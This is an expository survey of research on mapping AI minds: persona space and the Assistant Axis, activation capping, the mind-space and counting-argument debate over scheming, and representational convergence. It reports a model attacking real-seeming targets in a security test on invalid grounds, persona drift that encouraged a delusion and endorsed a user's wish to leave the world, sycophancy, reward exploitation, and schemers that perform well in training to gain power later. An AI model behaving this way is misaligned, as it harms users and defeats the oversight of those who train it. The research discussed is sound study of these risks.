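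In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the July security test in simulation. They found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning during the test often gave invalid grounds for thinking that the targets were simulated, so its answers to direct questions poorly predicted how it would interpret the situation during the task.

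Conduct can still be predictable. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its responses on average, even where people were evenly split, so its past answers to a question would predict its next one well. *Your LLM, Your Style* therefore proposes profiling models from their behaviour in set situations. Such a profile still has to hold in new situations, and Kocielnik and colleagues' results for sycophancy suggest that some tendencies will not.

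### A map of the characters inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for character there instead of asking the model to describe itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They start from the idea that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and post-training then teaches it to play one character by default, the helpful Assistant. They call their map of the characters a single model can play "persona space".

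To build it, they listed 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from editor and gamer to oracle, ghost and hive. Claude also wrote five sets of instructions for each role, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The model answered every question under each set of instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all.

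A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of activations for every word or word fragment. Lu and colleagues took the activations from a middle layer and averaged them over the responses that played a given role, treating each average as one point. They averaged full and partial performances separately, which gave 377 to 463 points per model. They then ran PCA on these points, with roles in place of the models in the earlier table of scores and activations in place of the benchmarks.

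Between 4 and 19 axes, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. That is few compared with thousands of activations, but a chart with two or three axes still omits much of the variation. On ordinary chat responses, persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the responses.

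To compare the three maps, the researchers measured how closely each role lined up with an axis in each model, then correlated those values between models. They could not compare the maps directly because the thousandth activation in Gemma does not correspond to the thousandth in Llama.

| PCA axis | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
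| Third | 0.56 | near 0 |

The first axis runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. In Qwen and Llama, the second axis runs from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles to systematic ones. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their labels for the third axis. The first is therefore the only axis we have good reason to think is more than a peculiarity of one or two models.

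Even that agreement depends partly on the list of roles, which was the same for all three models. A list full of mythical beings and office jobs is likely to produce an axis that separates the two. A list of 275 occupations might have produced a different axis. Lu and colleagues do have some evidence that the axis is more general. When they used 240 traits instead of roles, the first axis ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter.

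When the models answered without a role, their average position lay almost at the end of the first axis, among the consultants and reviewers, but well inside the range of the other axes. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" directly, as the direction from the average of the fully played roles to the average of the default responses. Its cosine similarity with the first PCA axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, which means the two directions were less than about 45 degrees apart. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so this is a strong match, although the axes are not identical.

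### Steering as a causal test

A direction might separate characters without affecting the model's behaviour, much as a thermometer reading varies with the weather without causing it. Researchers can test this by steering the model, which means changing its activations along the direction, and observing whether its behaviour changes.

Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was a language model called Qwen. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. All three models took on new identities more often when pushed this way. Qwen tended to take on human identities and Gemma nonhuman ones. With the strongest pushes, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical,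 poetic prose.

They also steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had not gone through post-training. These models only continue text, so they supplied openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end led the models to describe more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The direction therefore seems to reflect ideas about helpful people that the models acquired in pretraining.

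Nobody can run such experiments on a drawn map or a map of test scores, because moving a dot on those changes nothing in the system. Steering is the best evidence so far that an axis on a map of this kind represents something that affects behaviour. But a direction that changes behaviour when someone pushes on it may still play little part in the changes that occur in normal use. A strong push may also produce activations that the model would never reach by itself. The three models reacted differently, which suggests that the far end of the axis is not one character or even one type of character.

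### Position, drift and later behaviour

To study normal use, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations per subject for each pairing of tested model and simulated user. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the subject was emotional problems or the nature of AI, whichever AI model played the user.

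Forecasting a model's position proved easier than forecasting behaviour from that position. The researchers converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used these to predict the position of the reply. The R² was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position itself, but only 0.10 for the change in position since the previous reply. They infer that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on its previous position. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on its own nature moved it away. Some of the predictive success probably comes from telling coding messages apart from emotional ones, which anyone could do by reading them.

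Lu and colleagues tested whether position was related to conduct by pairing each of the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges. They recorded the model's position in its first reply, then asked harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. This is similar to the link between stated intentions and behaviour within a single conversation.

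Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. Farther away, the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A reader could have predicted that difference from the names of the roles, but not from their positions on this axis. The role instructions could also have caused both the position and the harmful answers. The evidence would be stronger if position predicted harmful answers among conversations that all began with the same instructions.

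Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. The rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the minimum. Suppose there were only two activations, with h = (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. The position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 0.8 too low. The rule therefore adds 0.8 times v, giving (1.48, 2.64), and the new position is exactly 3. If the position had already been above 3, nothing would have changed.

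They applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set the minimum close to the Assistant's typical position. They then replayed several conversations with the same user messages. In one, a user increasingly believed they had uncovered something about AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen originally encouraged the belief, but with capping it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified signs of serious emotional distress and suggested that the user also connect with other people. Capping did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

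Capping comes closer than ordinary steering to testing what happens in normal use, because it mostly reverses a movement that the conversation produced. But the replays are a few selected cases, so they don't show how often capping would help. A real user would also have responded differently to the changed replies. And the researchers chose the layers and the minimum partly for their results on the same four ability tests, so it is less surprising that capping didn't lower those scores.

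### Repeating the work in other settings

Lu and colleagues list several limits. They needed access to activations, so they used models that anyone can download. None was a frontier model or had training in step-by-step reasoning. AI models also played the users and did most of the scoring. In a check on 200 responses, the AI judge of harmfulness agreed with a person 91.6% of the time. Judgements of character may be less reliable. In Contreras's data, the models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that AI judges and the models they rate share assumptions that people don't.

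*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in Qwen with 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The resulting English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the result doesn't depend on using the full list. GPT-5.6 Sol then translated the material into 30 other languages. The axes from those languages had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English one, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

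Noise cannot explain the Swahili result. Two separate extractions of the axis agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If noise were the only difference between the languages, their axes should agree at about 0.93, the square root of the product of those two figures. The translations may be a weak point, because no person checked them. Across languages, similarity to English rose with the language's share of web pages, which suggests that the amount of training text matters. Chinese was an exception, at 0.62, even though Qwen's developer is Chinese and probably used a lot of Chinese text.

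A reading on the English axis does not mean the same thing in Swahili, even in the same network. In all 30 languages other than English, Qwen's default responses fell below the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set in English. Capping would therefore change the model's ordinary answers in those languages, especially the ones with the least text online.

What the axis measures is also uncertain. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true Assistant direction. Its experiments suggest that the contrast between the Assistant and a role-played character relies at least partly on the same machinery as the contrast between the Assistant and a story. The axis might therefore partly reflect whether the model is telling a story or explaining something, since bards, ghosts and leviathans mostly appear in fiction, while reviewers and consultants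 write reports. One could separate character from genre by having the model write a short story as a consultant and a technical manual as a ghost, then checking which lands nearer the Assistant end.

Models may be less stable when coding than the 15-turn conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models drifted from their usual manner during long sessions as coding agents. It measured drift by scoring answers to probe questions and checking whether replies kept to a simple required format. It did not track activations, so it cannot show whether the models also moved along the Assistant Axis. If they did not, a reading near the Assistant end would not guarantee the usual behaviour.

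Persona space is also narrower in scope than most maps of mind space. Its points are characters that one network can play, so it does not show how that network compares with others. Lu and colleagues cannot put Llama, Qwen and Gemma on a single map because the three models have no activations in common. They can only compare the patterns in the models' separate maps.

One result suggests differences between models. The traits closest to the default Assistant included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama. These descriptions come from the models' activations. If they also predict ordinary answers, people who read those answers without knowing which model wrote them should find Llama's the most diplomatic and Gemma's the most methodical.

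## The view that training predicts and location does not

Maps of ability and character both require testing a finished model. Other researchers start from how developers train a model, and expect that to predict more about the model than its position among all possible minds does. They developed much of this view in response to one picture.

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew mind space as a vast region in which all humans fit in one tiny dot. He surrounded the dot with the minds that people might become, first "transhuman" and then "posthuman". The rest of the region was for minds in general, including AI systems too strange to count even as posthuman. He thought two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia.

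Used modestly, this picture is a warning against generalising about all AIs. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* gives the reasoning. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs, a number with about 301 million digits. A single design is enough to disprove a claim that all of them have some property, or to prove that at least one does.

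A large number of cases doesn't make a general claim false. The claim that every whole number from 2 up to 2^1,000,000,000 has exactly one prime factorisation covers just as many cases, and it is true. The number of designs matters only if the property can vary from one design to another. Values and motives presumably can, so the warning is sensible. But it doesn't predict what any particular AI will be like, and Arbital allows that most designs might have some property in common.

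The stronger use makes a forecast. In a 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky argued that AI would almost certainly end humanity and described mind space as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. This picture suggests that an AI will probably land somewhere else and have values unlike ours. But calling this probable requires a probability measure, a rule that assigns a probability to each region, and a big region can have a low probability. For example, the ocean covers most of the Earth's surface, but very few people are born there.

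### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, calls the picture of mind space as a sphere extremely misleading. Real data with many dimensions rarely fill the space available to them. For example, recognisable photographs make up a minute fraction of the possible grids of coloured dots, most of which look like static. Pope expects that the powerful minds people could build soon would similarly lie along thin, tangled strands with vast gaps between them.

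Pope's reason is that few training methods work well. The best AI systems learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Pope thinks the brain does much the same. Developers also train them mostly on text that people wrote. He concludes that future AIs will be more like one another, and more like humans, than the sphere suggests. He also expects AIs to differ more because of their data than because of their architecture (the layout of the network).

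Pope cites two experiments as evidence that networks vary little. One trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. The other joined parts of separately trained networks into systems that worked. These results suggest that similar training leads to similar networks, but neither experiment measured values. Networks that vary along only a few dimensions can also be far apart, just as the two ends of a railway line can be.

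One reader replied that the two pictures barely conflict. If minds can vary along 40 dimensions and humans vary along only 3 of them, humans still occupy a small part of the space. Pope answered that the important question is how much of a mind the training data determine. If they determine most of it, developers can get close to human values by training on human text, without copying the brain. Experiments can address this question, whereas the original dispute was about the size of a space.

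Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at EleutherAI, raised a more basic problem when she asked someone who had called mind space enormously broad how anyone had put a non-arbitrary measure on it.

### Three ways to draw a random line

Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle, shows why her question matters. It starts with a circle of radius 1 and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

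One method is to pick two random points on the circle, join them with a chord, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The triangle's corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first point, so the probability is 1/3.

Another method is to pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if it passes less than half a unit from the centre. This is true for half of the points on the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

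One can also pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The chord is again longer than a side if the point is less than half a unit from the centre. Those points form a circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the large circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats its options as equally likely, but the methods have different options. The question has no answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. Spinning a pointer twice to choose the ends gives long chords a third of the time, while scattering darts evenly over the circle to choose the middles gives them a quarter of the time.

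The phrase "a random mind" has the same gap, as a toy network shows. Suppose the network multiplies its input by two settings in turn, and each setting can be 0, 1 or 2. There are nine combinations of settings but only four possible behaviors, since the network can only multiply its input by 0, 1, 2 or 4.

| What the network does | Combinations that do it | Probability if all four behaviours are equally likely | Probability if all nine combinations are equally likely |
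|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 5 | 25% | 56% |
| Copies its input | 1 | 25% | 11% |
| Doubles its input | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| Quadruples its input | 1 | 25% | 11% |

Developers start training real networks from random settings drawn from a known distribution, which provides a less arbitrary measure than most. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses that distribution to estimate the probability of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like a given trained one. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, the estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, roughly the probability of correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

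Any particular network is improbable, just as any particular deal of cards is, but random parameter settings would almost never produce a working language model of any kind. Training still produced Pythia. Training can therefore reliably produce a type of mind that occupies a tiny share of the space.

The measure may be more useful for comparing networks that do equally well in training. According to the "volume hypothesis", training tends to end at the kinds of network that fill more of the space. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that did badly on new data filled smaller volumes than those that did well, as the hypothesis predicts. They think its strongest version, in which volume and training performance alone determine where training ends, is probably false for real networks. Scherlis and Belrose compared networks by their outputs. Nobody has yet used such a measure to compare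 volumes for honest and dishonest goals.

### Counting schemers

The most developed argument from the size of a space concerns scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It must want coins, something closely correlated with coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time. Any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins now, so that its developers leave it alone and it can gain power later. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

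The argument assumes that the model understands its situation and that scheming would work. Even then, Carlsmith does not accept the last step as it stands, because it treats training as a random draw. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. In his example, which uses invented numbers, there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of training can halve the number of goals still in play. A hundred extra steps would cancel that advantage, and he has heard that training a very large model may take over a million. He adds in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure instead of a count.

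He relies more on what he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that a model could end up scheming in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023.

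Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. A network that has learned a general rule must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers. There are "more" memorisers, so by the logic of counting, training should produce one.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network trained on 992 problems, which leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that get every training problem right. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 new problems right. Yet the network learned to add numbers that were not in its training data.

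Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that memorised the training data, scoring almost perfectly on it but no better than chance on new data. These networks' settings were often close to those of normal networks, but ordinary training didn't produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument and nearly every other argument for scheming are worthless, and put the probability that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

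### Which steps survive

The parody counts every function once, like the 25% column in the toy example. Training behaves more like the other column, where some behaviours correspond to many more settings than others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a counting argument can allow for this. A simple program needs few instructions, and the rest of its memory can contain anything, so many complete programs behave in the same simple way. A count weighted by simplicity predicts that networks will learn general rules. It might still favour schemers, since "score well for the sake of some goal or other" could be simple to specify.

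The reply works, but it makes the conclusion depend on whether schemers are simple in the sense that matters to real training, which counting can't settle. Belrose and Pope think they aren't, because scheming requires long chains of reasoning and a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues. Carlsmith also suspects that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs any gain from having a simpler goal. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives a reason for worry. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a cruder rule that fits almost all of the training examples may be easier for a network to learn, even if the examples fully specify the right behaviour.

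Carlsmith defended the hazy version with an example in which Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob played golf last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, should barely change that estimate. Similarly, the fact that networks don't merely memorise is evidence against scheming only if the same tendency in training works against both memorising and scheming. It may not, since a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

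This shows that the parody is weak evidence against scheming, but not how much weight scheming deserves. Bertrand's problem applies again, because the probability depends on how the possibilities are divided. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. Carlsmith raises this difficulty and calls his hazy argument "unprincipled and informal".

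Another reply, from a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, is that the choice of measure hardly matters because friendly goals have a small share under any reasonable one. Others have added that a measure could give friendly goals a large share only if someone built a lot of specific information about human values into it. That is plausible for a measure on all possible goals or programs. But training on human text supplies a great deal of information about human values, and whether it supplies enough is an open question. One critic compares the argument to counting DNA sequences. Perhaps very few of the sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but legs are common because evolution favoured them.

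An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) partly supports both sides. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Both goals fit the training data. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to collect it. Good results in training therefore don't reveal which goal a system has learned, but a few well-chosen training examples can sometimes settle the question. They wouldn't settle it for a schemer, because a schemer would collect the moved coin too.

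So the premise holds, but the inference from it fails. A capable model could do well in training for many different reasons, and we can't tell which from its score alone. Nobody can turn that into a probability without evidence about what training favours. The estimate of 0.1% needs such evidence too, because refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but isn't evidence that it won't happen.

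### Deriving traits from pressures

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agrees that the space is large and that animal intelligence is only a point or a small cloud in it. But he bases his expectations about each kind of mind on the pressures that shape it. Animals have to keep a body alive, compete and live in groups, and he attributes their fear, their drives for power and status, and their skill at reading one another to these pressures. Training puts different pressures on language models. The last column of the table below adds a possible test for each of his claims.

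| Pressure on the model | Trait that Karpathy derives | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | It can imitate any kind of writing in its data | Leave out one kind of writing and see whether imitation of it gets worse |
| Reinforcement learning on set tasks | It guesses at how the task works in order to collect the reward | Count how often it exploits a faulty grader before and after this training |
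| Selection for daily use by the public | It flatters users | Select one version by user votes and another by accuracy, then compare how often each gives way |
| No equivalent of death for failing a task | Its abilities are very uneven | Check whether its strengths match the tasks it trained on |

These claims are easier to test than a position on a drawn map, because each names a cause that a developer could change. They also apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, if its developer has decided how to train it. Their main weakness is that people had already noticed most of these traits when Karpathy wrote the essay, so it mainly explains them after the fact. He also doesn't say how often a model will show them. A pressure towards flattery might make a model give way to users more often on average, but knowing this isn't enough to predict what it will do in a particular conversation. Kocielnik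 and colleagues found that sycophancy changed with the surrounding text, which suggests that individual conversations differ greatly from the average.

Karpathy's contrast with animals, which implies that language models have no inborn drive to preserve themselves or dominate others, is harder to test. Models learn from people who do have such drives, and he admits that this complicates the contrast. He can attribute a model's resistance to being switched off to imitation, and a lack of resistance to the absence of an evolved drive. Training two models that differ only in how much of their text describes people or machines fighting for survival would help to separate these explanations.

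### Data against architecture

Pope and Karpathy both give training data a leading role, and direct evidence supports this in one area. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. They measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on general text and on the correct answers to test questions. Both losses fall as a model trains, and plotted against each other they trace a curve.

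Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The curve hardly moved when the model's size changed, or when Llama's architecture was replaced with Mamba's, which processes text very differently. So two models that trained on the same data and predict general text equally well should do about equally well on the test questions, whatever their architecture.

This is good evidence because Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one factor at a time, but its scope is narrow. The models they trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, and the study measured prediction, not values or conduct. Llama and Mamba are both neural networks that learn by predicting text, so the result doesn't show that the difference in architecture between a language model and a brain would matter little.

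In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's belief in a single reality behind appearances. If they were right, the choice of data would matter less. If the hypothesis held without limits, even very different data would eventually lead to the same representation of the world.

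The main test used 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, an image model picked the 10 most similar images and a language model picked the 10 most similar captions. The score was the share of these neighbours that the two models had in common, and it was higher for more capable language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more items to choose from. With 1,024 items, one pair of models scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of 10. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 images. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop.

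In a small collection, both models match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. When the collection is large, the image model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The scores were still far above chance, so the models share broad categories. But Koepke and colleagues found no sign that they are converging on the finer details. Better language models scored higher, but this improvement levelled off among recent ones. Whether a model learns from images or text seems to make a lasting difference.

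### What counts as the same representation

Other tests disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger models can look more alike than they are. Models with more activations per layer get higher similarity scores on some measures, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400, so the deeper pair has many more chances of getting a high score by luck.

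Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that each caption went with the wrong image, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence in the overall pattern of similarities then disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Koepke and colleagues doubt that this match is local, because comparing 10 neighbours out of about 1,000 items picks up only broad categories.

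The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the way it handles the best match over layers can remove the overall trend, so they consider the question of global convergence still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between their results hard to interpret.

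Comparing models raises a problem much like Bertrand's paradox. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether models converge until someone specifies what to compare and which differences to ignore. A comparison that ignores enough differences will match almost any two models on a small sample, while one that requires exact distances to agree generally can't match models of different sizes. Two models may also agree on one collection of texts and differ on another.

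Models with similar internal representations can also behave differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to language models and compared the models' representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), on which a score of 1 means that two models' representations have the same overall pattern of similarities. They split each model at the layer where its activations first indicated whether its answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seemed to take in problems in similar ways but produce answers differently.

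These scores lacked the kind of correction that Gröger and colleagues recommend. The correction matters because pairs of untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864, while pairs of trained ones scored only 0.612. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so a high score by itself isn't evidence that two models have learned the same thing. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture, so data can't account for all of it.

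### Whether similar training is an axis

To find out what makes models similar, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025, *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*) trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models. They varied the share of training examples that the two models in a pair had in common, from none to all. In nearly every setting, pairs with more examples in common had more similar activations.

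They also kept the data fixed and changed the task. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. At one extreme, one model learned to name the shape and the other to name the digit. At the other extreme, both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour. The models became more similar as their tasks did. The effect was strongest when both the data and the tasks overlapped. Describing models as "trained on similar data" therefore leaves out what each model was trained to do with that data.

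The claim that training predicts behaviour and location does not is too strong. In these experiments, the overlap between two training sets runs from 0 to 1, so it gives a measured distance between models. Using such distances to predict a model's behaviour means using its location on a map of how systems came about, rather than what they can do. Pope's argument also depends on location in this sense, since he expects AIs to be close to humans because they learn from human text.

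Unlike the maps in earlier sections, a map of training lets a developer locate a planned model before building it and change its position to see what happens. The map is much less useful to outsiders, because the companies behind the leading models publish little about their training data.

This view also needs its own rule for measuring distance between training histories. Two collections of text may share no documents but cover the same subjects in the same style. They are then as far apart as possible when measured by shared documents, but almost identical when measured by subject. A child and a language model learn from almost none of the same sentences, yet both learn largely from what people say. Whether that makes their training close depends on which similarities in training lead to similar behaviour, and experiments so far have tested this only between neural networks.

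## Which choice of axes is principled

Any measured distance between minds, or between training histories, depends on the axes used. No amount of test results can show which axes are right, because the same results fit many different sets of axes equally well.

### The same scores on different axes

In factor analysis, each test has a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly that factor influences scores on the test. If the factors are uncorrelated and every score has the same spread, the model requires that

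R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where R is the table of correlations between tests, Λ is the table of loadings, and Ψ is the part of each test's variation that it shares with no other test. Turning the axes through an angle multiplies Λ by a rotation matrix, Q. Turning them and then turning them back changes nothing, so QQᵀ is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1. Therefore

(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

and the rotated loadings predict exactly the same correlations. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, say that the loadings are identifiable "only up to rotation". More data would not help, because the equation holds however many models take the tests.

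The invented loadings below show what this means in practice. The last two columns are the first two after a turn of 45 degrees.

| Test | Maths skill | Verbal skill | General ability | Lean towards maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Reading | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.71 | −0.28 |
| History | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

To get the correlation between two tests, multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. For algebra and history, the first pair of factors gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The second pair gives 0.50 − 0.18, which is also 0.32. The other five correlations match too. One analyst could use the first pair to report that models have two separate skills and no general ability, while another could use the second to report that a general ability influences all four tests equally, and that models also differ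 in whether they do better at maths or at words. No score on these tests could show that either analyst is wrong.

The rotation changes a model's coordinates from 1.5 on maths skill and 0.5 on verbal skill to 1.41 on general ability and 0.71 on the lean towards maths, but its distance from every other model stays the same. Whether two models are close together therefore doesn't depend on which pair of axes the analyst picks, although any claim about what the axes are does.

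Analysts usually choose a rotation by a further rule. Varimax, a popular one, rotates the axes so that each test loads either heavily or hardly at all on each axis. Here it would favour the maths and verbal pair. Such axes are easier to name, but that is not evidence that the abilities of AI systems fall into easily named groups. Other rules allow axes that are not at right angles, so the factors can be correlated.

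### One factor, three or eight

Researchers who have run factor analyses on language models disagree even about the number of axes. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as one might expect from such a small sample. It scored 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

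In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, which they chose to represent four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. They found one general factor that influenced every test and a narrower one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing, rather than four separate abilities. An earlier version of the work, by Ilić alone, reported only the general factor.

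The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. If comprehension were the general ability behind the other two, language modelling and reasoning should correlate at 0.43 × 0.51, or 0.22, and they did. The same data could therefore support one general ability, much like comprehension, and two narrower ones. But with 29 models the match could easily be luck, since the margin of error on the observed 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

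Maimon and colleagues collected the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, including everyday language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They kept every factor that accounted for more variation than a single test does, and checked that the factors together covered 85% of the total variation. They say eight is a compromise between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is uniquely correct. Some of the factors are weak. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgement" is 0.38, so it accounts for only about 14% of the variation on the test that reflects it best.

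These studies all found that far fewer axes than tests are enough to summarise the scores. But they differ on what the axes mean, and classify even the same test differently. In HellaSwag, a model chooses which of four sentences best continues a description of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An expert on Burnell's team labelled it domain knowledge, but the team's analysis grouped it with comprehension. In Maimon and colleagues' analysis, it falls under everyday language understanding.

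### What the tested models have in common

The ADeLe Team blames such disagreements mainly on the collections of models and tests. José Hernández-Orallo, a member of the team, also worked on the three-factor study, so the team is partly criticizing his earlier method.

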